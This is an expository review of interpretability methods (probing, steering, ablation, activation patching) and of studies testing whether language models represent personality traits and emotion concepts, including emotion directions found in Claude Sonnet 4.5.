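The result v is a direction that points from one average to the other. To score a new text, they project its activations onto v, which measures how far the activations lie along that direction. For each emotion direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all K = 171 emotions instead:

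v(e) = μ(e) − (1/K) Σ μ(k)

The researchers derived a direction for each emotion from 1,200 stories, ignoring the first 49 tokens of each story, where the emotion might not yet be apparent. The directions sometimes responded to things other than emotion, so the researchers also removed from them the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

A difference of means can point in a different direction from the best probe. Suppose one activation equals fear plus some irrelevant noise, and another contains only the noise. The best classifier subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the noise. The difference of means ignores the second activation, because frightened and calm texts differ on average only in the first. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the general result that a standard linear classifier uses the direction Σ⁻¹v, where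 v is the difference of means and Σ describes how activations vary within each class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ helps the classifier separate the classes, but adding the resulting direction to a model's activations would also change things unrelated to fear.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that probes trained without a penalty on large weights can rely heavily on directions that have almost no effect on the network's output, which the paper calls "dead weight". Difference-of-means directions avoid this problem, but they include every average difference between the two sets of texts. If the frightened characters are mostly children, the direction will partly represent childhood. Closely matched texts reduce such confounds, but even a direction without any shows only that activations vary with the concept.

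### Why decodable doesn't mean used

A model's activations carry a great deal of information about the text, but its later layers may ignore much of it when predicting the next word. Similarly, someone could work out the weather from a shop's receipts, because umbrella sales rise when it rains, even though the till doesn't use the weather to add up a bill.

Walsh and Barkett tested whether Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, uses the distinction between realized and paper gains or losses when deciding how much to risk. They derived a direction in the model's activations from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in this distinction. The direction also separated the two kinds of prompt in new examples written by a different model. If Gemma used the distinction, its wagers should vary with activation along this direction. An increase of one standard deviation predicted a wager 84 francs higher, but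 after the researchers controlled for features such as the subject and the amount of money, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs, the correlation between activation and wager was only 0.07.

They also added the direction to Gemma's activations while it answered 648 prompts. The median change in both wagers and risk ratings was zero at every strength, and the average wager rose slightly whether they pushed towards "realized" or "paper". This is good evidence that the direction didn't control Gemma's choices, but it doesn't rule out that another representation in the model did. Gemma may also have learned the concept poorly. When asked directly which losses were realized, it scored close to chance, although some of those prompts accidentally repeated the instructions.

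For larger and better-studied concepts too, what a probe can read may have little effect on a model's output, so only an intervention can show whether the model relies on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started with a probe for truthfulness and split a model's activations into many smaller features. Changing the features most closely aligned with the probe's direction flipped 6.1% of the model's answers, while changing features chosen partly for how active they were flipped 17.6%. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations such as a category's parent were often readable in Qwen3 14B, but the directions that carried them had little influence on its word predictions.

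### Steering, and effects the model would not produce by itself

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a direction v to its activations as it runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly a direction is added. If adding a fear direction makes a character run away, the direction can influence what the character does. But any large enough change might disrupt the model, so researchers also try random directions of the same size. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) uses this control for pleasant and unpleasant states. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) also tests directions at right angles to the emotion directions. Neither kind of control reproduced the selective effect of emotion steering.

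A random direction can be too weak a control for a steering experiment. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. They built each direction from activations on examples of the task, then tested it on prompts whose examples were scrambled. In Llama, only the translation direction worked. In Qwen, a random direction had little effect, but three other meaningful directions of the same size worked at least as well as the past-tense direction. With only a random control, the Qwen effect would have wrongly appeared specific to the task.

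Shih and colleagues also measured how far the activations moved when the models received correct examples instead of scrambled ones. The steering directions were 77 times as large as this natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. At full size, they produced 54% and 82%, respectively, of the effect of copying in activations from the correct prompt at every remaining layer. When shrunk to the size of the natural change, the directions produced less than 2% of that effect. Steering made the models do the task without recreating the activations that normally accompany it at that layer.

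An intervention on a model's activations can produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism that the model doesn't use on ordinary text. This can happen because a network computes some output for any activations, including ones that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a pathway that is inactive on ordinary text and happens to give the expected answer. A researcher could then make a character flee by adding a "fear" vector to the model's activations, and wrongly conclude that the same mechanism operates in unsteered stories.

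Researchers can check whether an intervention pushes activations outside their natural range by comparing altered activations with natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for Gemma 3 and found that the altered activations stayed within the natural range for the same positions. Similar changes at the next token had much less effect on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption couldn't explain the result.

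A more demanding test checks whether the model reasons from the altered state. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a position through a series of moves, then edited its internal record of the current position without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited position 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match. A direction that only pushed the model towards a particular answer wouldn't produce this change. Similarly, a direction that really represents fear should lead a character to act differently depending on whether the dog is ahead on the path or outside a closed door.

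### Ablation and concept erasure

Steering adds something to a model, while ablation takes something away to see whether the model needed it. (Researchers can also ablate training data by leaving out certain kinds of text.) The simplest method removes a single direction from the activations:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

where v has length 1. It's tempting to conclude that the model needed the concept if its performance collapses, and didn't need it otherwise.

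*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that a drop in performance after ablation doesn't prove the information was removed, and that unchanged performance doesn't prove the information was unimportant. Suppose a network stores the same fact y in two places, so that its hidden state is h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read the fact perfectly. If later layers relied on the first copy, performance collapses even though the information is still there. If they relied on the second, performance stays the same even though the network uses the fact. In small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, new probes matched the accuracy of the original probes after this kind of ablation in every case tested.

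Concept erasure tries to remove every linear trace of a concept from a model's activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with an existing algorithm, iterative nullspace projection. It trains a probe, removes the directions the probe uses, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. They then let the model continue from the altered activations and measured how its predictions changed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

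Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, a 2018 model that predicts words from their context, by erasing linguistic information from it and measuring its word-prediction accuracy. Erasing information about broad parts of speech cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing information at random cut it only to 89.7%, so BERT was using the part-of-speech information. A probe identified whether a word started a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer, yet erasing that information left word prediction at 94.2%. Across six grammatical and naming properties, the probe's accuracy didn't predict how much erasing a property would impair word prediction.

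The phrase-boundary result, though, came from runs in which BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, somewhat more than random removal did. A model may therefore use information in one task but not in another.

Erasure can also remove other information correlated with the concept. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining its final layer. If performance recovers, the loss of that property can account for the damage. A concept can also survive erasure in a nonlinear form. Other parts of the network may take over from a disabled one, so ablation can make an important component look minor. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, mention an earlier finding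 that such backups made up for about 70% of a lost component's contribution.

Erasing more than one direction can reverse a conclusion drawn from erasing a single direction. Jiang tuned two small pretrained models to track odd and even counts. Removing single directions had little effect, but removing 256 directions found by repeated probing lowered the models' above-chance accuracy by 71% and 89%. Removing 256 random directions lowered it by less than 3%.

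### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with two prompts that differ only in the fact of interest, such as whether Ruth is asleep or watching while her son moves the money from the kitchen to the hall. Researchers run the model on the sleeping version and save its activations. They then run it on the watching version, replace one activation with the saved one, and check whether the answer shifts from "hall" towards "kitchen". They can repeat this across layers and components to find where the model carries the difference between the two stories. Patching tends to disturb a model less than setting activations to zero, because the inserted values come from a real run.

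To measure the shift, researchers usually compare logits, which are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Sahin and colleagues use the change in the difference between two logits:

s = (kitchen′ − hall′) − (kitchen − hall)

The marked values come from the patched run. Suppose the watching story originally gives "kitchen" a logit of 2 and "hall" a logit of 6. If patching changes these to 5 and 4, then s = (5 − 4) − (2 − 6) = 5, a clear move towards the answer that fits a false belief. Probabilities would be harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In patching experiments on GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice between logit difference and probability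 changed how important the same token appeared.

The logit difference can also mislead. If a patch merely damages the model and lowers the logit for "hall" from 6 to 2, then s = (2 − 2) − (2 − 6) = 4, even though the logit for "kitchen" stayed at 2. Checking both logits separately helps avoid this mistake.

Patching can test whether an activation is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour, depending on the direction of the patch. The activation is sufficient if restoring it in a run that lacks the relevant information brings the behaviour back. It is necessary if disrupting it in a normal run makes the behaviour disappear. Suppose a model needs to combine the facts that Ruth slept and that the money moved. Disrupting either one will break the answer, but restoring only one will not bring it back. If two components each carry the whole answer, restoring either one works and disrupting only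 one does no harm.

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction within an activation, in the hope of isolating a single concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can produce an illusion. The chosen direction may be a mixture of two others:

v = (v(disconnected) + v(dormant)) / √2

The disconnected part differs between the two prompts, but it doesn't affect later layers. The dormant part can change the answer, but normally has the same value for both prompts. Patching along v uses the difference in the disconnected part to switch on the dormant part. The answer then changes as if the researchers had found the model's representation of Ruth's belief, although neither part normally carries her belief to the output. Makelov and colleagues found examples of this in real language models, and argue that it is less likely when researchers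 patch the main stream of activations that passes between layers.

### Results that would justify saying a concept is used

Each test has weaknesses, so a convincing case needs several tests that fail in different ways. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly argues that evidence from interventions is strongest when patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Together, the following results would justify saying that a model uses a concept such as fear and doesn't merely match familiar text. A model could use a concept without producing all of these results, for instance if it stored the concept in a form that linear methods miss.

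1. On newly written items, the model's behaviour changes when the concept changes and stays the same when only the wording does. Semantic similarity alone doesn't predict this.
2. A probe or direction found in one kind of text also responds to the concept in ordinary documents that never name it.
3. Erasing the concept until a new probe can't recover it harms the behaviour much more than erasing the same number of random directions.
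4. Adding the concept to a run that lacked it, by patching or by steering within the natural range, produces the behaviour. Random directions and directions for other concepts don't.
5. The effect depends on the situation in the way the concept implies. Fear of a dog leads a character to turn back on the path but to stay inside the house.
6. These effects appear in prompts that neither mention the concept nor ask about it, and that played no part in finding the direction.

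## Whether knowledge of personality traits goes beyond memorised questionnaires

Psychologists most often describe personality with the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience, and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel other negative emotions). In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) trace these traits back to a 1936 inventory of about 18,000 words for describing people. Over the next half-century, researchers condensed the inventory by finding which words people tend to apply together. For example, people who call someone talkative usually call them outgoing too, so both words count towards extraversion.

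Extraversion is a construct, a variable that psychologists can't observe directly and so infer from several measures, usually questionnaire items. One item in a short Big Five questionnaire is "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and people choose a number to show how much they agree. Agreeing lowers their extraversion score, because reserved people are less extraverted.

A construct gets part of its meaning from how it relates to other constructs. People who score high on neuroticism, for example, also tend to be anxious, lonely and less satisfied with their lives. Psychologists call this web of relationships the nomological net, a term Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl coined in 1955 (Hommel and Arslan, 2025). They measure each relationship with a correlation, which runs from −1 (one score falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (both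 scores rise together in a straight line).

A language model that had only memorised a questionnaire could recite its items and perhaps identify which trait each one measures. If it had also learned the concept of neuroticism, it should be able to infer how someone who worries a lot would answer a questionnaire about loneliness.

### What models remember of the questionnaires

Personality questionnaires are common on the web, often with their scoring instructions, so contamination of training data is likely. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) measured it in 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using four questionnaires that cover the Big Five, values, moral concerns, and "dark" traits such as narcissism.

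In one task, the models had to fill in the most informative word of a questionnaire item, as in "I see myself as someone who is ___". They recovered the exact word 39% of the time on average. In another task, they had to identify which trait or value each item measures, and their average F1 score was 0.94. F1 combines the share of items assigned to a trait that belong there with the share of the trait's items that the model found. A perfect score is 1, and guessing among the Big Five would score about 0.2.

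Han and colleagues count the sorting result as evidence of memorisation, but the wording of an item often indicates its trait. Anyone who understands the words "reserved" and "extraversion" can match them without having seen the questionnaire. Han and colleagues compared the models' scores with random guessing, but comparing them with scores on newly written items would have been a better test. If models sorted new items just as well, their high score on the old ones would not be evidence of memorisation.

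The results for individual models suggest that sorting doesn't depend much on remembering the wording. Qwen3 14B recovered only 29% of the hidden words and GPT-4.1 nano 27%, yet they scored 0.94 and 0.92 at sorting. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.88 at sorting but was worse than chance at saying how many points each answer is worth, which it should have known if it had memorised the scoring key.

The gap between 39% and 0.94 is therefore consistent with models knowing what trait words mean, but it doesn't rule out contamination. A model that fills the blank with "quiet" gets no credit even if it has seen the item many times. The 39% is also hard to interpret by itself, because a model can guess some hidden words from the rest of the sentence and no model is known to be free of contamination.

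When Han and colleagues gave the models only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, the models' text was on average no closer to the real item than a one-line definition of the trait. Memorisation seems to be increasing, though, as GPT-5 recovered 79% of the hidden words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 64%. A well-known questionnaire is therefore a poor test of what the strongest models understand.

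Similarity of wording can also explain a good deal of how well models group questionnaire items. *Measuring How LLMs Internalize Human Psychological Concepts* (Hamada, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2025) used 43 questionnaires, each of which experts had divided into two to six categories. GPT-4 rated how similar every pair of items was, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), and a clustering algorithm grouped the items by these ratings. The groups matched the experts' categories for about 66% of items, compared with 56% for GPT-3.5, 48% for the much older BERT and 32% for chance.

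However, an OpenAI embedding model, which only converts text into lists of numbers, performed about as well as GPT-4. This task therefore provides no evidence that GPT-4 does more than recognise which sentences have similar meanings. Hamada and colleagues also compared the similarity ratings with the correlations between people's scores on eight measures of mood, temperament and self-presentation. Agreement was moderate when they used the mean rating for each pair of measures (r = 0.41) and stronger when they used the median (r = 0.73). Wording alone therefore predicts many of the links between constructs.

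New questionnaires avoid the problem of memorised items. In an *iScience* study, researchers had GPT-4 write personality items based on the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, and on astrology. According to ITEdgeNews' *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict human responses, study finds*, GPT-4 then predicted the average answers and the correlations between questions before anyone had taken the tests.

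GPT-4 can't have memorised the answers, because it predicted them before anyone had responded to the items. However, it wrote the items itself and may have written unusually typical ones. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* reports that GPT-4 still produced items resembling a personality test when the researchers gave it a Bosch oven manual as source material. The researchers cautioned that predicting average answers doesn't show that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

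### Filling in the rest of a person's answers

A harder test is to have a model predict some of a real person's answers from their other answers. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, used data from 816 people in China who had completed a Big Five questionnaire and nine other scales, on topics such as stress, anxiety, coping, resilience and self-compassion. They gave a model each person's 20 Big Five answers and told it to play that person and fill in the other nine scales. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, received no worked examples and no training on the data.

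This differs from giving a model a questionnaire about itself, where the scores may not measure human traits at all. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) found that a single response tendency accounted for 47.1% of the differences among 50 models across 45 questionnaires.

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the models reproduced the web of correlations. They calculated the correlation between each Big Five trait and each of the other measures twice, once from the people's real answers and once from the model's. They then plotted the model's correlations against the human ones and fitted a straight line:

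r(model) = k × r(human) + c

R², the fit of the line, measures how well the human correlations predict the model's. It is 1 if the model gets the whole pattern right, including which correlations are strong, weak or negative. The slope k measures how strong the model's correlations are relative to the human ones. Gemini 2.5 had an R² of 0.92 and a slope of 1.42, so it reproduced the pattern closely but made the correlations too strong. If the constant c is close to zero, a human correlation of 0.50 would become about 0.71 in Gemini's answers. Liu and colleagues report an R² above 0.88 for the models in general, and every model had a slope above 1.

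To test whether similar wording could explain this, they built a baseline from a model that scores how relevant one text is to another. They used its scores as fixed weights to predict each person's answers from the 20 Big Five answers, and reversed the predictions for reverse-scored items. The baseline's correlations had an R² of only 0.52 against the human ones, so the language models were using more than the similarity this baseline captures.

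The other knowledge the models used could have come from people's own writing or from psychology papers, and we can't tell which from the result. Either way, the knowledge would go beyond questionnaire items, since the model would have to apply it to a particular set of answers.

The R² describes the whole sample, and the models were much worse at predicting individuals. For the five models on which Liu and colleagues give detailed figures, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.44. A correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between people. Much of the shortfall is due to the task itself, because 20 answers about personality aren't enough to determine how stressed someone is. Even algorithms trained on the data did only somewhat better. Still, the conclusion that models can "precisely predict" individuals' traits is too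 strong.

Liu and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some models wrote out before answering. The models typically summarised the person first, for example as sensitive and prone to worry, and then answered as someone fitting that summary would. Other language models read this reasoning and recorded which of the 20 answers it relied on. When summed by trait, these attributions correlated at 0.98 with the weights of a statistical model trained on the human data, compared with 0.79 for attributions derived from the similarity baseline. For individual questions, agreement with the trained model was only 0.21. The models seemed to pick the right trait but not to distinguish its more informative questions from the less informative ones.

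This is good evidence about how models make their predictions only if the written reasoning records the computation, and it may not. A model can reach an answer one way and then write a plausible justification for it, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute how far written reasoning can be trusted. In that case, a language model reading the justification would recover the reasons that sound right, which for a familiar trait such as neuroticism are probably the correct ones.

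One test doesn't depend on trusting the reasoning. Models received either the extracted summary alone or the summary with the 20 answers. With only the summary, the average correlation between Claude's predictions and people's real scores fell from 0.44 to 0.40, and the other models showed similarly small drops. With both, predictions improved a little. So a few sentences about a person contain most of what the models can use, and models respond to them sensibly. The experiment can't show whether the models relied on such a summary in the original task.

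### Why models exaggerate the correlations

Liu and colleagues think the slopes above 1 arise because models filter out noise. People misread questions, lose concentration and answer differently depending on their mood. This random error weakens the correlations between questionnaires, and psychologists often correct for it with a standard formula:

r(corrected) = r(observed) / √(α(x) × α(y))

Here α estimates each questionnaire's reliability from how consistently people answer its items. If two questionnaires each have a reliability of 0.75, an observed correlation of 0.45 becomes 0.60. When Liu and colleagues corrected the human correlations this way, the models' slopes fell to around 1. On this account, the models had described how the traits themselves are related, without the errors people make when they fill in questionnaires.

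Gemini may have exaggerated the correlations without using any knowledge of psychology, because any method that fills in many scores from a few answers tends to exaggerate them. Suppose neuroticism correlates with anxiety at 0.5, and the rest of the variation in anxiety comes from other things, such as debt or illness. Someone who knows only a person's neuroticism can do no better than predict anxiety from it. These predictions don't account for debt or illness, so predicted anxiety rises in perfect step with neuroticism, and the correlation between them is 1 instead of 0.5. An ordinary linear regression that Liu and colleagues fitted to their data had a slope of 1.55, which is higher than Gemini's.

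Another problem is that models' answers vary too little. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models with people on questionnaires about work. In the median model, answers to a typical item had about half the spread of people's answers. According to the paper, this narrow range makes models' answers look more reliable than people's and makes the items correlate too strongly with one another. Liu and colleagues had cited the high reliability of models' answers, 0.87 on average against 0.75 for people, as evidence that the models filter out noise. High reliability could equally mean that models leave out real differences between people.

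Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tested the noise-filtering account on a different dataset, the answers of 272 Taiwanese university students to seven questionnaires in Traditional Chinese. The questionnaires covered the Big Five, empathy, mood, loneliness, peace of mind, satisfaction with life and whether people see themselves as independent of others or connected to them. Together they had 114 items and yielded 16 scores. Hsu and colleagues gave a model each student's answers to one questionnaire and had it answer the other six as that student. They repeated this with each of the seven as the starting point, whereas Liu and colleagues had always started from the Big Five.

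The 14 models tested came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had between 0.5 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Seven were base models, and the other seven were the same models after instruction tuning, which is post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Larger models reproduced the human pattern better. The correlations were too weak in small models and too strong in most of the larger ones, with slopes from 0.52 to 1.53.

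When Hsu and colleagues corrected the correlations between the seven whole questionnaires for unreliable answers, the slopes of the models with at least 7 billion parameters were still 1.19 to 1.39, so noise in the students' answers didn't seem to explain all of the exaggeration. But when they corrected the correlations between the 16 separate scores instead, the slopes fell to between 0.62 and 0.92. Several of those scores come from only two items, which makes their reliability hard to estimate and can make the corrected human correlations too large. With only the five most reliable scores, the slopes were again above 1.

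Traits that were unrelated among the students also tended to have a mildly positive correlation in the models' answers, typically about 0.10. Multiplying the human correlations can't produce this error. Hsu and colleagues suggest that one possible cause is a tendency to agree with whatever an item says, but they didn't test it. Models also exaggerate correlations outside personality research. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews work in which models simulated philosophers whose views on different questions correlated too strongly. It also reviews work in which neither describing a respondent nor further training got the correlations of the World Values Survey right.

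### Looking for the web of traits inside a model

Hsu and colleagues then examined the models' activations to see whether a model represents traits as related to each other in the same way they are in people. For instance, its directions for loneliness and negative mood would be similar.

To find a direction for loneliness, the researchers gave the model a set of 114 answers in two versions, one with the highest possible values on the loneliness items and one with the lowest. All the other answers were random. The model then answered open-ended questions, such as how the person spends a weekend, and they averaged its activations over the text it wrote. The direction was the difference between the two averages. They did the same for the other 15 scores, measured the angle between every pair of directions, and calculated how closely the 120 similarities tracked the 120 human correlations.

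The two sets correlated fairly well in the largest instruction-tuned models, at 0.66 in Qwen 14B, 0.42 in Qwen 7B and 0.37 in Llama 8B. The correlation was close to zero in the small models and never exceeded 0.14 in the base models. Controlling for the similarity of the items changed it by less than 0.03 in every model, so similar wording didn't explain the match. The exact size of the match is less certain, because the researchers picked each model's layer after seeing the results. With the layer fixed at about 60% of the model's depth, the correlation for Qwen 14B dropped from 0.66 to 0.51.

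They also trained probes to predict a student's score on one questionnaire from the activations of a model that had seen only the student's answers to another. The probes read the activations just before the model answered. In the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, 78 of 96 such predictions were better than chance, with an average correlation of 0.29. The probes worked about as well in base models. The table compares the two kinds of model. "Internal match" is the correlation between the similarities of the directions and the human correlations. The slopes show how strong the correlations are in the probe's predictions and in the model's own answers, where 1 means as strong as in people.

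| Model | Internal match | Slope from probe | Slope from answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, base | 0.13 | 1.70 | 1.28 |
| Qwen 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.66 | 1.77 | 1.53 |
| Llama 8B, base | −0.06 | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.37 | 1.70 | 1.35 |

The high probe slopes could be due to noise, so they don't establish that every model represents strongly connected traits and that weaker models fail to express them. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose answers had a slope of 0.52, had a probe slope of 1.47. To check whether the probing method could produce such slopes by itself, Hsu and colleagues created 272 artificial students whose scores had the human correlations, turned the scores into random patterns of activation, added noise, and ran the same analysis. A correct method would have returned a slope of 1. With little noise, the slope was only slightly higher, but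 with a lot of noise it rose to about 1.5.

Much of the apparent exaggeration inside the models could therefore come from the probe. Hsu and colleagues estimated the expected inflation for each of the nine models they had probed and subtracted it, which left between −0.09 and 0.66. The remainder still correlated at 0.88 with the slopes from the models' answers. The subtraction is rough because their estimate of the noise came from a different analysis.

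A more basic limitation is that the probes were trained on the students' real scores, so they could learn from those scores how the questionnaires relate. Suppose a model's activations contained only a copy of the loneliness answers in the prompt. A probe trained on enough students would learn that lonely students are less satisfied with life and would predict satisfaction from the copy, even if the model did not represent any connection between the two. Shuffling the activations among students reduced the slope from 1.70 to 0.25, which shows that the activations carry information about the particular student, but not that the model, rather than the probe, had linked one trait to another.

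The directions don't have this weakness, because Hsu and colleagues found them without using the students' scores. This makes the contrast between base and instruction-tuned models more interesting, but it doesn't show that base models lack the web of traits. The method relies on text that a model writes in the role of the person described, and a base model may be worse at staying in the role. Hsu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may organise information already present in the base model, but they haven't tested this. The base models' answers did reproduce much of the human pattern. Before instruction tuning, Qwen 14B even exaggerated the pattern in its answers, although its internal match was only 0.13. A model can therefore connect traits in its answers without having directions that this method detects.

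Across all 14 models, those with a closer internal match tended to exaggerate the correlations more (r = 0.68). The relationship was strong among the instruction-tuned models and almost absent among the base models. A correlation across 14 related models can't show that the directions produce the answers, so Hsu and colleagues also tried steering. In the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, pushing along one trait's direction, fitted to the students' scores, changed the answers about other traits in a way that weakly resembled the human correlations (r = 0.28). With the directions from the earlier analysis, the resemblance was weaker and could have been due to chance.

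They conclude that they haven't shown that a model uses these directions to get from one questionnaire to the next. The evidence for personality therefore falls short of the previous section's standard for saying that a model uses a concept. Models connect traits in what they write, and some arrange traits internally in much the same pattern as people's scores, but nobody has shown that this internal arrangement causes the connections in their writing.

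### Knowledge of people or shared stereotypes

Even a model that connects traits well may be reproducing what people believe about personality. Most people who see a stranger do something kind will assume that the stranger is also honest. Psychologists call such assumptions an implicit personality theory. These assumptions are common in novels, gossip and job references, so a model trained on text would learn them whether or not they are true.

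Language models showed signs of knowing about personality traits beyond memorised questionnaires well before they could role-play. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) extracted correlations between trait words from 18 older models and compared them with the correlations in people's ratings. The models' correlations mostly had the same sign as those in the human ratings but were much stronger. None of the models separated neuroticism or intellect, a trait close to openness, from the broadest pattern in the data.

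Geng and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They used a website where 3.4 million volunteers had rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave, and calculated the correlations between ratings on 385 of these scales across about 2,000 characters. They then had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct respond to everyday situations as characters from each end of a scale, and took the difference in its activations as the direction for that trait. The similarities between the directions correlated at 0.77 with the correlations between the human ratings, and at 0.71 after the researchers removed comparisons between near-synonyms.

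The two main patterns in the directions resembled intellectual competence and social warmth, which psychologists in the 1960s had identified in people's impressions of one another. Part of the match came from what the model had learned about the characters, because the prompts named both a character and the trait ("You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning"). On a set of 220 traits, leaving out the characters' names lowered the match from 0.78 to 0.64.

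Those ratings record impressions, since nobody can check how brave a fictional character really is, and Geng and colleagues say they didn't measure true dispositions. Their directions also reflected how characters come across. When they used the directions to judge characters from lines of dialogue, the results agreed moderately with the human ratings (a median correlation of 0.33), but some characters were misjudged because their speech doesn't match their personality. Little John's blunt lines made him look cold and selfish, while the volunteers saw him as a warm companion.

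Hsu and colleagues tested the same Qwen model and found a match of only 0.42 with students' descriptions of themselves. This would be expected if the model had learned how people seem to others better than what they are actually like, but the comparison is weak because the two teams studied different traits in different languages and used different methods to find their directions.

The exaggerated correlations fit the stereotype account too. People judging someone they barely know rely mostly on their assumptions, so their ratings of different traits should correlate more strongly than people's ratings of themselves. *Asymmetry in Judgments of Personality* tested this prediction on Big Five ratings and concluded that people see others as less differentiated than themselves. A model that must fill in nine questionnaires from 20 answers is in much the same position as someone judging a stranger.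 However, the exaggeration doesn't establish that the model uses stereotypes, because a linear regression also exaggerates the correlations without using any.

Stereotypes may also be harder to separate from facts than the objection assumes. Around 1980, Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued that when people rate others from memory, the correlations between traits come mostly from the meanings of the words rather than from which behaviours actually occur together. They concluded that personality traits are largely a fiction. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, replied that meaning is involved in observing behaviour as well as in remembering it. If they were right, word meanings carry some information about how people behave, and a model that learned only the meanings would still have learned something true. Questionnaires can't show how much of this information the meanings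 carry, because people answer them in the same words.

Asking models to predict the correlations themselves is a better test of the stereotype account. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025), models, laypeople and academic experts predicted how strongly people's answers to pairs of personality items would correlate. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were more accurate than the vast majority of both the laypeople and the experts. If these models had learned only one ordinary person's assumptions, they should have done about as badly as an ordinary person.

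But a model learns from millions of people, whose individual mistakes partly cancel out, so it may be fairer to compare it with a crowd. When Schoenegger and colleagues took the median prediction of each group, the experts did better than the general-purpose models on most measures. A crowd's shared assumptions can be more accurate than any one member's and still be stereotypes. Telling the accounts apart requires pairs of traits that most people wrongly expect to go together, such as two admirable but unrelated qualities. On these pairs, a model that follows shared assumptions would make the same mistake as the crowd, while a model that had learned how people actually answer would avoid it.

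## Whether emotion concepts inside a model change what it does

Researchers have altered a model's representations of emotion concepts while it was running and seen its decisions change. The evidence on personality traits is weaker, because researchers have found internal patterns that resemble the human ones but have not shown that those patterns produce a model's answers. Most of the evidence on emotion concepts comes from one study of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by Sofroniew and colleagues.

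### How the researchers found the directions

The directions corresponded to 171 emotions, ranging from "happy" and "afraid" to "droopy" and "vindictive". For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, for a total of about 205,000 stories. The stories were meant to avoid naming the emotion. In one story about desperation, a man whose rent cheque has bounced takes his headphones to a pawn shop and sees his grandmother's ring in the display.

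Each direction is the average activation for one emotion minus the average across all of them, which removes what emotional stories have in common. The "desperate" direction therefore captures how desperation differs from other emotions, rather than how emotional stories differ from unemotional text.

To clean the directions of influences unrelated to emotion, the researchers took the patterns that accounted for half of the variation across a set of neutral dialogues and removed them from each direction:

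v′ = v − Σ (v · u) u

Each u is one of the neutral patterns, scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all of them. The main findings held without this step, though the readings were noisier.

The resulting directions are arranged much as psychologists map human emotions. They differ most along a dimension from unpleasant to pleasant, which accounts for 26% of the variation. The next dimension, with 15%, runs roughly from low to high intensity. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, these two dimensions correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 and 0.66. When an algorithm sorted the directions into ten groups, most of the groups made sense, although "spiteful" and "vengeful" ended up with "proud" and "triumphant". Sofroniew and colleagues give this map little weight because they expect that simple word embeddings might produce a similar one.

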